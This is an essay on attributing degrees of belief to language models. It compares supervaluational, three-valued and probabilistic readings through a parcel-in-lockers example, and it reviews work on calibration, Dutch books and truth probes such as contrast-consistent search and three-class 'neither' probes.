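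Williamson argued that a related proposal rules out "Saul is brave, but David is braver", because David's greater bravery would make "Saul is brave" less than fully true. Iacona and Iaquinto answer that David can be braver than Saul without "David is brave" being truer than "Saul is brave". Parcels of 30 and 40 kilograms are both heavy under either cutoff, so "This parcel is heavy" gets the value 1 for each, although one weighs more.

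The alethic interpretation makes little sense for the lockers, since a parcel in locker 2 is not partly in locker 1. On the epistemic interpretation, the value is a sentence's credibility, or how strongly it is rational to accept it. "In 1" can have a credibility of 0.7 and still be false. Credibility also differs from credence. If the evidence supports 0.7 and a model's state gives locker 1 a credence of 0.95, the model is overconfident. Credibility and credence follow the same formulas, so we cannot use the formulas to determine which one a given number measures.

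The older theory is a coarse version of this one that keeps the values 1 (supertrue) and 0 (superfalse) and replaces everything in between with 0.5 (undetermined). Iacona and Iaquinto state that all their results survive this replacement. The logic does, but the parcel is a counterexample to the addition rule. "In 1", "in 2" and "in 1 or in 2" would each get 0.5, but the rule requires the last to get 1.

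What the weights add is a ranking of the open possibilities. On the older theory "in 1" and "in 3" are equally undetermined, so it gives a model no reason to try locker 1 first. Far-fetched completions also become harmless, because a roof leak with a weight of 0.001 lowers the value of "the parcel is dry" by at most 0.001. The price is that somebody now has to choose the weights as well as the completions, and nothing in the parcel text supports 0.7 over 0.4. Iacona and Iaquinto admit a related problem: their weights are precise numbers, while the notion of an admissible completion is itself vague. (The probabilistic reading can respond by using a set of probability functions instead of one.)

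### What would count as a completion for a language model

Someone who attributes a set of completions to a model has to say what those completions are. They could be sampled continuations. We would run the model on the parcel text many times and record where the parcel turns up in each continuation. Iacona and Iaquinto treat statements about the future similarly. For these statements, their extensions are "histories", possible courses of events that branch from the present, just as continuations branch from a prompt, each with a probability.

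But a continuation consists of words rather than the events that make up a history. *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (Shanahan, 2024) describes a language model in the strict sense as a model of how words are distributed in human language. Shanahan's earlier *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) denies that the bare model makes judgements, though it allows that training may produce mechanisms that deserve a higher-level description. One option that Hofweber and colleagues consider is that a model's internal states merely help to predict text. If so, a continuation that puts the parcel in locker 2 is a likely piece of writing, not a possibility that the model recognises.

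Even if the states do represent the world, continuations are awkward substitutes for completions. Many never mention the lockers again, so they don't fill in the missing facts. The usual formula for token probabilities gives every token a nonzero chance, so for nearly any claim, some possible continuation contradicts it. Without a filter, almost nothing would be supertrue. Weighting the continuations by their probability helps, but those weights reflect how people write. For example, the parcel is probably in the last locker opened far more often in stories than in real post offices.

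Clarifying the question works better for ambiguity. If the lockers are "next to the bank", a researcher can ask the model about a riverside and a branch office separately and keep whatever it affirms both times. Each occurrence of the word needs its own clarification, because one sentence can use both meanings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* gives an example from Lewis: "Scrooge walked along the bank on his way to the bank". The entry also reports Michael Tye's objection that a sentence which would be true on every clarification is not yet true, because nobody has clarified it. The user normally means only one thing, so asking which may be more useful than giving an answer that holds on both meanings. Clarification does not help with the lockers question itself, which is already clear.

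The last candidate for a completion is a character, but a character is a speaker, not a way of filling in the facts. A model trained on text by many kinds of writer can answer as a careful clerk, a joker or a liar, and we might count as believed whatever all of them would affirm. The careful clerk is not a completion, because the clerk leaves the parcel's location open. The liar denies even that the parcel is in one of the three lockers, which the text states outright, so if we include the liar, that statement is no longer supertrue. To exclude the liar, we would have to know which characters answer sincerely, and that is much of what we hoped to learn by attributing beliefs.

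Researchers can still make use of a character by holding it fixed. A researcher could tell the model to answer as a truthful clerk and describe one full arrangement of the lockers that fits the text, then repeat the request many times. If the parcel's location varies while the clerk stays the same, a change of character cannot explain the variation. These descriptions would be better candidates for completions than raw continuations are, but the researcher would still have to show that the model uses the same possibilities when it answers questions about the parcel.

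## The probabilistic reading: one degree of belief for each answer

On the probabilistic reading, the weights on the completions describe the model's own state, whether or not the evidence supports them. The model's degree of belief in a statement is the total weight of the completions in which the statement is true.

We write cr(A) for the credence in A. The completions in which A is false have the remaining weight, so cr(not A) = 1 − cr(A). The addition rule for "or" carries over from weighted supervaluations, so cr(A or B) = cr(A) + cr(B) − cr(A and B).

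Conditioning covers suppositions and new information. To find the credence in A given B, we drop the completions in which B is false and rescale the rest so that they add up to 1 again:

cr(A given B) = cr(A and B) / cr(B), provided that cr(B) is not 0.

If locker 1 is empty, lockers 2 and 3 remain, with weights of 0.2 and 0.1. These add up to 0.3, so the credence that the parcel is in locker 2 becomes 0.2 / 0.3, or 2/3.

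| Statement about the parcel | Credence at first | Credence given that locker 1 is empty |
|---|---|---|
| in 1 | 0.7 | 0 |
| in 2 | 0.2 | 2/3 |
| in 3 | 0.1 | 1/3 |
| in 1 or in 2 | 0.9 | 2/3 |
| in 1 or not in 1 | 1 | 1 |
| in 1 and in 2 | 0 | 0 |

The degree of belief in "In 1 or in 2" drops from 0.9 to 2/3. This cannot happen on the other two readings, where an open statement either stays open or becomes settled. On the probabilistic reading, only 0 and 1 are permanent, so a model can become less confident as it learns more without making a mistake.

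The credences in the parts of an "and" statement limit the credence in the whole but do not determine it. Suppose a model's credence is 0.7 that the parcel is in locker 1 and 0.6 that it is dry. By the bounds in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014), its credence in both together can be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.6. The exact value depends on whether locker 1 is under the leaking roof, so a model that kept only the two numbers could not calculate it.

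### Coherence and sure losses

Suppose a model, asked in separate conversations, gives 70% for locker 1, 40% for locker 2 and 10% for locker 3. Each percentage can be treated as the price in cents at which the model would buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if the parcel is in that locker. If the model buys all three tickets, it pays $1.20 and collects $1, so it loses 20 cents whichever locker holds the parcel. If the percentages had added up to 80%, it would have lost 20 cents by selling all three.

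Bruno de Finetti proved that such a loss is possible exactly when the numbers break the rules of probability. In the version in *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews 2026), a set of stated probabilities avoids a sure loss if and only if some probability function agrees with all of them. For the parcel, some weighting of the three completions must therefore produce every stated number. No weighting produces 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1, because weights must add up to 1 and these numbers add up to 1.2.

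Andrews measures incoherence by the largest profit that an opponent can guarantee per dollar staked. In the example this is 20 cents on $3 worth of tickets, or about 6.7 cents per dollar. Lowering all three percentages by 6.7 points would remove the incoherence. Computing this measure doesn't require knowing where the parcel is, so it is a suitable test for questions that the text leaves open. Andrews recommends keeping the model in one role throughout, since the answers it gives as a careful clerk and as a joker need not agree.

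A model has no money to lose, and even a person can refuse to bet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* also mentions Alan Hájek's point that an opponent who took the opposite side of each bet would give the incoherent person a sure gain. So the loss is best understood as a sign that the stated numbers cannot all come from one set of weights.

Incoherence is sometimes excusable, because coherence requires a credence of 1 in every logical truth, however complicated. Someone who cannot tell whether a sentence is a logical truth may have good reason to be only half confident in it. Coherence also allows very different credences. For the three lockers, credences of 0.01, 0.01 and 0.98 are as coherent as 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1.

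### Calibration and the Brier score

If a model is calibrated, about 70% of the claims to which it gives a credence of 0.7 are true, about 20% of those to which it gives 0.2 are true, and so on. When used to grade forecasts, the Brier score is the average squared difference between the model's credence in each claim and the outcome, counting true as 1 and false as 0. Lower scores are better.

Suppose that seven out of ten parcels are in locker 1, and three forecasters give their credences that each parcel is there:

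| Credences in "in 1" | Calibrated? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 for all ten parcels | yes | 0.21 |
| 1 for five parcels, all of them in locker 1; 0.4 for the other five, two of them in locker 1 | yes | 0.12 |
| 0.95 for all ten parcels | no | 0.27 |

The score of 0.21 is the average over the ten parcels of seven squared errors of 0.3² and three of 0.7². That forecaster is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell one parcel from another. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, use a constant forecast of this kind to argue that calibration is too weak a test by itself. They add that calibration depends on the choice of questions. If we kept only the three parcels that were not in locker 1, the same forecaster would give 0.7 to three false claims.

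A forecaster can be coherent without being calibrated. Someone who gives the three lockers probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 for every parcel is coherent, but isn't calibrated if a third of the parcels end up in each locker.

A model can also be calibrated but incoherent. Suppose a researcher asks about six claims for each parcel, three saying that it is in a particular locker (1, 2 or 3) and three saying that it is not. Exactly three of the six are true wherever the parcel is, so a model that answers "50%" every time is perfectly calibrated on these questions. But its credences for the three lockers add up to 1.5, so it would pay $1.50 for a set of three tickets, one on each locker, that returns $1 in total.

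Dawid proved in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* that coherent forecasters who learn each outcome before making the next forecast must be certain that they will be calibrated in the long run. They can still be wrong. Suppose it has rained on only 20% of the days for which a forecaster announced 30%. By Dawid's argument, it would be incoherent for the forecaster to correct for this by announcing 20% when they would otherwise say 30%, because that 30% already takes the whole record into account. Dawid considers this a problem for the theory of coherence.

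Most chatbots, by contrast, rarely learn whether their earlier answers were right. Kadane and Lichtenstein showed in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (1982) that without such feedback, a coherent forecaster expects to be calibrated only under further conditions.

Checking calibration requires many similar parcel texts and the true location of each parcel. If a researcher invented the parcels, they have no true locations, so the researcher can test coherence but not calibration.

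### What a credence of 0.5 leaves out

Suppose there are only two lockers and the clerk chose between them by tossing a coin. If the coin is fair, the credence that the parcel is in locker 1 should be 0.5. If the coin is bent and nobody knows which way, a model with no reason to favour either side will also assign 0.5. A model might also assign 0.5 to the claim that a nine-kilogram parcel is heavy, because half the weighting over admissible cutoffs for "heavy" falls below nine kilograms.

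These cases respond differently to new information. Suppose the same coin sent an earlier parcel to locker 1. If the coin is fair, the credence for the next parcel stays at 0.5. If the bias is unknown and the model began by treating every bias as equally likely, the credence rises to 2/3. After *n* parcels, *r* of which went to locker 1, the credence is (*r* + 1)/(*n* + 2), a formula Dawid uses for a similar example. In the case of the heavy parcel, weighing it again would not change the credence, but learning how the user applies the word "heavy" might.

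A full set of credences therefore records the difference, because it includes what the model would believe given new information. A single reply of "50%" does not, so a researcher has to ask follow-up questions to find out which case applies.

Some philosophers think that assigning one degree of belief to each answer still leaves something out. Many people would rather bet on a coin they know to be fair than on one with an unknown bias. If their credence in heads is 0.5 for both coins, the two bets have the same expected payoff, so the credences give no reason for the preference.

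### Sets of probability functions

One response is to represent a state of belief by a set of probability functions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the set to a committee whose members each have precise credences. Every member gives the fair coin a 0.5 chance of landing heads, but for the coin of unknown bias, the members' credences cover every value from 0 to 1.

The parcel text doesn't support any particular weights, so we could admit all of them. If the text added that clerks are at least as likely to use a lower-numbered locker as a higher-numbered one, we could drop the functions that disagree:

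| Statement about the parcel | All weights admitted | Lower-numbered lockers at least as likely |
|---|---|---|
| in 1 | 0 to 1 | 1/3 to 1 |
| in 2 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1/2 |
| in 3 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1/3 |
| in 2, given not in 1 | 0 to 1 | 1/2 to 1 |
| in 1, 2 or 3 | 1 | 1 |
| in 1 and in 2 | 0 | 0 |

If we admit all weights, the probabilistic reading reduces to the supervaluational one. Supertrue statements get a degree of belief of 1, superfalse ones get 0, and undetermined ones get the whole interval from 0 to 1.

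The intervals leave out some of the information in the set. For example, weights of 2/3, 0 and 1/3 fit the first three intervals in the last column, but they are not in the set because they make locker 3 more likely than locker 2.

Allowing all weights also makes learning difficult, because a model in this state could not learn from hints. Suppose the clerk says, "I think I used locker 1." Every function that gave locker 1 some intermediate credence now gives it a higher one. But for any value between 0 and 1, some function in the set started low enough to end up there, so the interval is still 0 to 1.

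The main objection to sets concerns decisions. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, imagines someone who is offered two bets in quick succession and knows in advance that both are coming. Applied to the parcel, they are:

- Bet A loses $10 if the parcel is in locker 1 and wins $15 otherwise.
- Bet B wins $15 if the parcel is in locker 1 and loses $10 otherwise.

Together, bets A and B guarantee a gain of $5. Anyone with a single credence will want at least one of them, because A has a positive expected gain at credences below 0.6 and B has one at credences above 0.4. But if a person's credences span an interval from 0.1 to 0.8, the expected gain ranges from −$5 to $12.50 for A and from −$7.50 to $10 for B. Each bet seems optional, so the person may turn down both and give up a certain $5. Elga concludes that perfectly rational people always have precise credences. Betting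 by the midpoint of the interval would avoid the problem, but Elga replies that this rule would bring back the precision that sets of credences were supposed to avoid.

Elga later accepted that the argument does not defeat one rule. In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012), he considers a person who always picks the option with the best worst-case expected gain and who plans ahead. This person foresees that accepting A will lead to accepting B, which guarantees a total gain of $5, and that rejecting A will lead to rejecting B, which gains nothing. So the person accepts both. But under the same rule, people should sometimes pay to avoid relevant information. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, defend sets of probabilities more generally and argue that people who have them can make reasonable sequences of decisions.

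Elga's argument is about perfect rationality, so even if it succeeded, it would not show that a language model has precise credences. A more pressing difficulty for attributing beliefs to models is that sets are hard to test. If the interval for locker 1 is wide enough, almost any answer or bet fits it. A single credence gives sharper predictions, so it makes sense to test those first.

### Measuring a model's credences

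Researchers who report a model's confidence usually get it from a next-token probability, the share of sampled answers that agree, or a percentage that the model states. Some use the score of a probe instead. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, defend three claims about this practice:

- Researchers generally mean it literally when they attribute credences to models.
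- It is plausible that models have credences, but the evidence is inconclusive.
- Even if models have credences, the usual techniques may not measure them.

They support the claim about meaning by ruling out two other readings of "the model is 70% confident." Researchers attribute confidence in claims about the world, not only in which word comes next, so they argue that the phrase isn't just shorthand for a token probability. Many researchers also want models to be honest about their own uncertainty, and a model could be calibrated merely by imitating a calibrated person, so the phrase doesn't just mean that researchers have extracted a useful, calibrated number.

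Keeling and Street set aside models' own reports as evidence of credences, because training on human text would lead a model to talk about confidence whether or not it had any. A better argument is that credences would explain some abilities, such as navigating a simulated space, although statistical patterns in language might explain those too. Probes that recover whether a statement is true from a model's internal activity provide some support. But a probe could succeed equally well by detecting desires that happened to correlate with the truth, and a state that tracks truth need not come in degrees.

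The parcel example illustrates their doubts about measurement. The next-token probabilities are 0.6 for "Yes", 0.25 for "No" and 0.1 for "The". We could use 0.6 as the credence in locker 1, but "Sure" and "Absolutely" would also be affirmative answers, so we should add their probabilities. Some of the remaining probability belongs to words unrelated to the question, so we might divide by the total for "Yes" and "No", which gives 0.6 / 0.85, or about 0.71. But this leaves out "The", which may be the start of "The text leaves that open", the best answer to the question. "Probably" and "unsure" also express attitudes to the claim, and Keeling and Street see no clear way to combine the probabilities of these words with that of "Yes". Rewording the question can also change all these numbers.

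The share of sampled answers depends on settings that have nothing to do with the parcel. Temperature, for example, controls how strongly the software favours likely tokens. Suppose "Yes" and "No" are the only options and have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 at a temperature of 1. At 0.5, the share of "Yes" answers rises to about 84%, and at 2 it falls to about 60%. Keeling and Street suggest that a temperature of 1, with no unlikely tokens removed, is the least arbitrary choice, but they find no positive reason to expect the resulting share to match a credence. Matta and colleagues likewise list the match as an assumption, which most work based on sampling leaves unstated. There is some reason to expect a mismatch, because a model with a credence of 0.7 in locker 1 that always gave its best guess would answer "locker 1" every time.

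A stated percentage at least concerns the right claim. Keeling and Street object that it comes from random sampling, so the model could have given a different number. The objection is weak because averaging many replies reduces random error. Bias is a more serious problem. If the model tends to state the percentages that people usually state, averaging will not correct this.

A probe score does not depend on sampling, but it depends on the probe as well as the model. A score of 0.7 for "The parcel is in locker 1" means that the model's internal activity resembles, to some degree, its activity for the true sentences in the probe's training set. Training the probe on different sentences could change the score without changing the model or its credences, if it has any.

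So none of these numbers is a credence by definition, though any of them could be evidence of one. Smolin and Wilder treat a model's outputs as noisy signs of one hidden number, so they don't have to choose one output as the true credence. This would not fully satisfy Keeling and Street, who take credences to be real states that cause behaviour. A hidden number could predict a model's answers without corresponding to any state of that kind. An interpretationist would not require such a state.

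## What probes of a model's internal activity find for statements that are neither true nor false

The three readings imply different internal activity in a model that has processed the parcel text. If the model has a credence in each statement, its activity for "The parcel is in locker 1" should lie between its activity for true statements and for false ones. If it marks statements as true, false or undetermined, open statements could share a separate pattern that need not lie between the other two. The supervaluational reading agrees with the three-valued one about simple statements, so a probe can distinguish these two readings only by using compound statements.

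### How researchers train a truth probe

A researcher starts with statements of known truth value, such as "The city of Riga is located in Latvia". The model processes each statement, and the researcher records the list of numbers that one layer produces, usually at the last token. A linear probe consists of a second list of the same length, θ, which researchers call a direction, and a constant β. For a statement with activity *h*, the score is

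score = *h* · θ + β,

where *h* · θ means multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. Training adjusts θ and β until true statements mostly score above zero and false ones below it. A further function, the sigmoid, squeezes the score into the range from 0 to 1.

The simplest direction is the average activity for true statements minus the average for false ones. Marks and Tegmark (2023) used it in *The Geometry of Truth*, on statements chosen to be uncontroversial, unambiguous and simple. According to *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024), Marks and Tegmark's probes worked on datasets other than the ones they were trained on, and shifting a false statement's activity along the direction made the model more likely to call it true. Clear-cut statements were a sensible choice for finding the direction, but using only these meant that open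 statements had no influence on it.

### Contrast-consistent search

Burns and colleagues (2022) introduced a method that needs no truth labels in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. For contrast-consistent search, the researcher writes each statement in two versions, one affirmed and one denied, and the probe gives them the scores p⁺ and p⁻. Training minimises the average over all pairs of

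(1 − p⁺ − p⁻)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term, the consistency loss, is zero when the two scores add up to 1. The second, the confidence loss, is zero when one of the scores is zero. The second term is needed because a probe could otherwise make the consistency loss zero by giving everything a score of 0.5.

| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
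| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

This is the wrong incentive for an open statement. The pair (0.5, 0.5) has a loss of 0.25, while either extreme has a loss of zero, so training pushes the statement to one side or the other, with no preference between them. If the two versions get the same probability, the lowest possible loss is 0.20, at (0.4, 0.4). A coherent credence of 0.7 in locker 1 has a loss of 0.09. The loss also doesn't account for how the lockers are related. A probe that rates "in 1", "in 2" and "in 3" as certainly false has a loss of zero on all three pairs, although the text puts the parcel in one of them.

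The strength of the push toward extreme scores depends on the data. The probe has one direction for all statements, so it can't be fitted to each one separately, and a statement from outside the training set may still get a middling score. But training can reduce the loss for all statements at once by enlarging the entries in θ, since, as Schouten and colleagues point out, a linear probe's confidence depends only on their size. Multiplying them all by ten turns a pair of scores of 0.6 and 0.4 into 0.98 and 0.02. This doesn't change the model's activity, so an extreme score from such a probe is weak evidence of how sure the model is.

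Levinstein and Herrmann found the method unreliable on negated sentences. Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*, later proved that a probe for any yes-or-no property that flips between the two versions can have exactly the same loss as a probe for truth. In their experiments, unsupervised probes failed to find the truth when some other feature was more prominent. If the parcel text included a clerk's guess about the locker, for example, the probe might find the clerk's opinion instead.

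### A third class for invented names

In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Germans Savcisens and Tina Eliassi-Rad trained probes with a third class, "neither", alongside "true" and "false". They used 16 open models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, with about 3 to 14 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). In each of their three datasets, about half the statements contain "not".

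| Dataset | Statements | Of which neither | Example of a neither statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 7,252 | 1,752 | The city of Staakess is located in Marbate. |
| Drugs | 6,903 | 1,000 | Alostat is indicated for the treatment of candigemia. |
| Words | 8,500 | 3,500 | Kharter is not a synonym of a greging. |

They first tested whether ordinary true-or-false probes could recognise the statements that were neither true nor false by rejecting both labels. They used conformal prediction, which compares a new statement's score with the scores of statements whose labels are known. The probe rejects a label if the new statement fits it worse than about 90% of the known statements fit their own labels. If exactly one label remains, the probe outputs it; otherwise it outputs "neither". A statement in the gap between the true group and the false group would fit both labels badly, so the probe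 would output "neither".

Most of the invented cities did not land in the gap. These are the results for the mean-difference probe in five of the models:

| Model | Called true | Called false | Called neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, chat version | 79% | 19% | 2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 66% | 17% | 17% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B, chat version | 38% | 59% | 3% |
| Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B | 34% | 23% | 42% |
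| Gemma-7B | 4% | 79% | 16% |

The same sentences count as mostly true in one Gemma model and mostly false in another. The two models are unlikely to hold opposite views about Staakess. More likely, the direction fitted to statements about real cities picks up something besides truth, and sentences with invented names score high or low on it by accident. Reading such a score as a credence would therefore be seriously misleading.

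The new probe has three linear classifiers, one each for true statements, false statements, and statements that are neither. Each separates its class from the other two, and a final step converts their scores into three probabilities. The probe uses every token in the sentence because a statement like "The city of Riga is located in Latvia" isn't true or false until the last word. The first stage of training is based on the assumption that at least one token in each sentence carries the signal. The next stage selects the highest-scoring tokens from the part after "located in" and fits the final classifier to them.

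The table shows the Matthews correlation, averaged across models. This measure of classification is 1 for perfect performance and 0 for chance. The probe had to classify every statement.

| Trained on | Tested on cities | Tested on drugs | Tested on words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.96 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Drugs | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Words | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.87 |

Statements that are neither true nor false form a third class that is easy to find, and a probe trained on statements about words works well on statements about cities. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad report transfer scores of 0.82 to 0.88, but those leave out every statement on which the probe abstained. With all statements included, the averages on unseen datasets are 0.63, 0.76 and 0.81. A simpler three-class probe, fitted only to the last token and never allowed to abstain, scored 0.61, 0.74 and 0.77. The mean-difference probe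 scored between 0.21 and 0.43. Most of the improvement over the mean-difference probe therefore seems to come from having a third class, and little from the more elaborate training. The simpler probe did much worse when applied to whole sentences, but it had not been trained on the other tokens.

The models' own answers often separated these statements from true and false ones less well than the probe did. When a multiple-choice prompt included options for "neither", the chat version of Qwen-2.5-14B picked them for 71% of the statements about invented cities. Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B never picked them and called 82% of those statements false, yet the three-class probe scored 0.97 on that model's activity for the city statements. The activity therefore contains information that distinguishes the statements about invented cities, but this information does not lead the model to choose the right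 option.

### The angle between true and false

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad found that the directions for "true" and "false" do not point in opposite directions, as they should if truth and falsehood were opposite ends of one axis. They measured this with effective rank, which for two directions ranges from 1 (both on a single line) to 2 (no preferred line). It was 1.93 for their probe and 1.73 for the plainer probe. Under the usual definition of effective rank, and for directions of equal length, these values correspond to angles of about 120 and 145 degrees, compared with 180 degrees for exact opposites.

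They conclude from the angle between the "true" and "false" classifiers' directions that models encode truth and falsehood as distinct signals. But their training method would produce such an angle anyway. Each classifier has to separate its own group of statements from the other two, including the "neither" group, so its direction points away from both. If the three groups sit at the corners of an equilateral triangle, the two directions will be 120 degrees apart, even if a single straight line runs from the false group to the true one. The angle confirms that the "neither" statements lie off that line, but it doesn't show that truth and falsehood would need separate directions if there were no "neither" statements.

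### What steering shows

To find out whether the model uses these directions, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad cut sentences off before the decisive word, as in "The city of Riga is located in". They shifted the activity at the last token towards "true" or away from it, and measured how the log-probability of "Latvia" changed. They did the same for a random sequence of tokens of equal length, because a shift can disturb all continuations at once. The quantity of interest is

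(change for "Latvia" towards true − change away from true) − (the same difference for the random sequence).

Suppose the shifts change the log-probability of "Latvia" by +0.5 and −0.3, a difference of 0.8, and that of the random sequence by +0.2 and −0.1, a difference of 0.3. The effect is then 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. The table gives the average size of this effect in standardised units, for the stronger of two shifts, and how often it was statistically significant across the 48 pairs of model and dataset.

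| Direction from | Effect size | Significant in |
|---|---|---|
| New three-class probe ("true") | 0.44 | 41 of 48 |
| Binary probe with a separate axis for negation | 0.41 | 40 of 48 |
| Plainer three-class probe ("true") | 0.33 | 34 of 48 |
| Mean-difference probe | 0.16 | 24 of 48 |

The directions clearly affect what the model predicts, but it is less clear that they do so because they represent truth. The effect size ignores the sign, and the significance test counts both increases and decreases, so a shift towards "true" that made "Latvia" less likely would also count as a success. A random sequence is also too easy a comparison, because a direction that made every country's name more likely would pass. A comparison with "Estonia" would have shown this.

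For open statements, the main gap is that nobody has steered a model along the "neither" direction. The evidence for this third signal is that a classifier can find it. This evidence meets the accuracy condition for attributing beliefs, but not the use condition.

### Open facts or unfamiliar names

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad describe their approach as three-valued, but they define the values through probabilities. A statement is true for a model if its probability, given what the model has learned, reaches a threshold. It is false if the probability of its negation reaches a threshold, and otherwise it is neither. For the parcel with weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, thresholds of 0.9 make "in 1" and "in 2" neither, "in 3" false, and "in 1 or in 2" true. Kleene's tables would leave that last statement undetermined. Even a probe that perfectly detected the third value, as the paper defines it,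 would fit a model with ordinary credences that somebody has sorted into three bins, so it would not support the three-valued reading.

No one can compute the probabilities in this definition directly, so the researchers instead applied the label "neither" to sentences with invented names. Their selection also favored familiar real names. The real cities have at least 30,000 inhabitants, and the researchers removed any real drug or disease whose name never appears in a set of widely used text collections. They also searched the web for each invented city, country, drug and disease and discarded any within a letter or two of a real one. A probe that detected only unfamiliar names would therefore separate the neither statements very well. It would also transfer from cities to drugs to words, because invented names are unfamiliar in all three.

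To separate the two explanations, an experiment would need all four of these cases:

| | Settled | Open |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar words | "Riga is in Latvia" | "The parcel is in locker 1", after the parcel text |
| Invented names | "Staakess is in Marbate", after a text that says so | "Staakess is in Marbate", with no text |

The Trilemma datasets contain only statements with familiar names and settled facts, and statements with invented names and open facts. A signal for open facts should also appear when the names are familiar, and a signal for unfamiliar names should also appear when the facts are settled. The datasets include neither of these cases because Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad chose simple statements whose truth does not depend on context. They acknowledge that someone still has to check whether invented names are a fair stand-in for facts that are unknown, ambiguous or dependent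 on context.

Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, come closer to varying only familiarity. They added statements from well-known fiction to the same datasets, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean", and also labelled these as neither true nor false. Their 21 models gave key words a higher average probability in the fictional statements than in the invented ones, which suggests that the fiction was more familiar.

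They then measured how many true statements a model stops accepting when it has to treat some statements that are neither true nor false as true. In one version of the test, the prompt opened with 100 fictional or invented statements, followed by a question about whether a real statement was true, false or neither. The table shows the median share of previously accepted true statements that models no longer classified as true. Each range covers two sets of opening statements.

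| Real statements about | After invented statements | After fictional statements |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | 51–53% | 17–27% |
| Words | 49–67% | 29–34% |

So models do not treat all neither statements alike. Familiarity made a large difference between two groups labeled "neither", which is a good reason to doubt that the label picks out a single kind of state. The size of the drop is harder to interpret, because a statement counted as given up whether it became "false" or "neither", and because a model that has just processed 100 sentences about nonexistent cities might reasonably stop treating the questions as being about the real world.

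In the other version, Dies and colleagues kept the model unchanged and retrained the three-class probe with some neither statements relabelled as true. Fewer than 2% of the true city statements, 4% of the drug statements and 8% of the word statements were reclassified. This is evidence about how the model's activity is arranged more than about any belief the model might give up. True statements stay separable from false ones however the statements with invented names are labelled. The study does not report how often the original "neither" classifier responds to statements about Bikini Bottom, which would have directly tested the familiarity explanation.

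Many of the true statements that models stopped treating as true are open in one of the ways described at the start. Dies and colleagues had another language model propose themes for these statements and reviewed the results by hand. Ambiguous names appeared for 10 of the 21 models, as in "Lima is in the United States", which is true of Lima, Ohio. Borderline category claims, such as "A violin is a string", appeared for 12, and obscure words for 15. The analysis is exploratory, but sentences like the one about Lima would make better test cases than ones about Staakess, because their words are familiar.

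### What a preceding text does to the score

"The parcel is in locker 1" follows a text, so we also need to know how a text changes a probe's score. Schouten and colleagues studied this in four models: Llama 2 with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, and two versions of OLMo with 7 billion, one from before training to follow instructions and one from after. In one set of prompts, they told the model that it was looking at a picture but gave it none. They then called a caption, such as "Four children are playing in some water", correct or incorrect, and used the probe to score a hypothesis such as "The children are wet". Without the caption, that hypothesis is open in much the same way as the parcel's location. A second set used school science questions, which the model might already be able to answer.

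The table shows average scores in the smaller Llama 2 model, for a mean-difference probe trained on prompts that included the premises:

| Premise | Pictures | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| supports the hypothesis, and the prompt calls it correct | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| supports the hypothesis, but the prompt calls it incorrect | 0.79 | 0.52 |
| none | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| contradicts the hypothesis, but the prompt calls it incorrect | 0.23 | 0.49 |
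| contradicts the hypothesis, and the prompt calls it correct | 0.16 | 0.16 |

The average score near 0.5 for hypotheses without a premise is consistent with the probabilistic reading but is weak evidence for it. The researchers centred the activity before training and computed each score from the contrast between a version ending in "correct" and one ending in "incorrect", which makes an average near 0.5 likely whatever the individual scores are. For example, the average would be 0.5 if half of the hypotheses scored 0.9 and the other half 0.1.

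The rows in which the prompt rejects the premise are more informative. If it is incorrect to say that four children are playing in some water, the children might be wet or dry, or there might be no children in the picture. The premise no longer settles whether the children are wet, so the score for that hypothesis should return to roughly its level without a premise. It does for science questions, but for pictures it stays at 0.79, nearly as high as when the caption is correct. Apparently, mentioning water is enough to raise the score for "wet", even when the prompt says the caption is incorrect. By analogy, a probe might score "The parcel is in locker 1" highly after a text that says "It is incorrect that the clerk used locker 1", although a competent reader would take that text as evidence that the parcel is not there.

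Irrelevant premises also changed the probes' scores. Schouten and colleagues replaced the letters of the premises at random, which produced sentences like "Biy ax pxss mh cqbsx kmasluhk." Such gibberish gives no evidence for or against an open hypothesis, so it should not change the score. It moved the score about as far as the real premise did for probes trained on prompts without premises, and about half as far for probes trained on prompts with premises. The second effect is smaller only relative to the effect of real premises, which is much larger for those probes.

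They also tried captions from other pictures, which moved the scores even further than gibberish did on the picture prompts. They count this as an error, but some of it may be good reasoning, because a caption about something else can still be evidence. If a picture fits the caption "Children all dressed the same are standing outside a building", it probably doesn't show men eating in a restaurant. The dataset also contains neutral pairs, whose captions neither support nor exclude the hypothesis. These would be the closest match to the parcel, but the published averages cover only the supporting and contradicting pairs.

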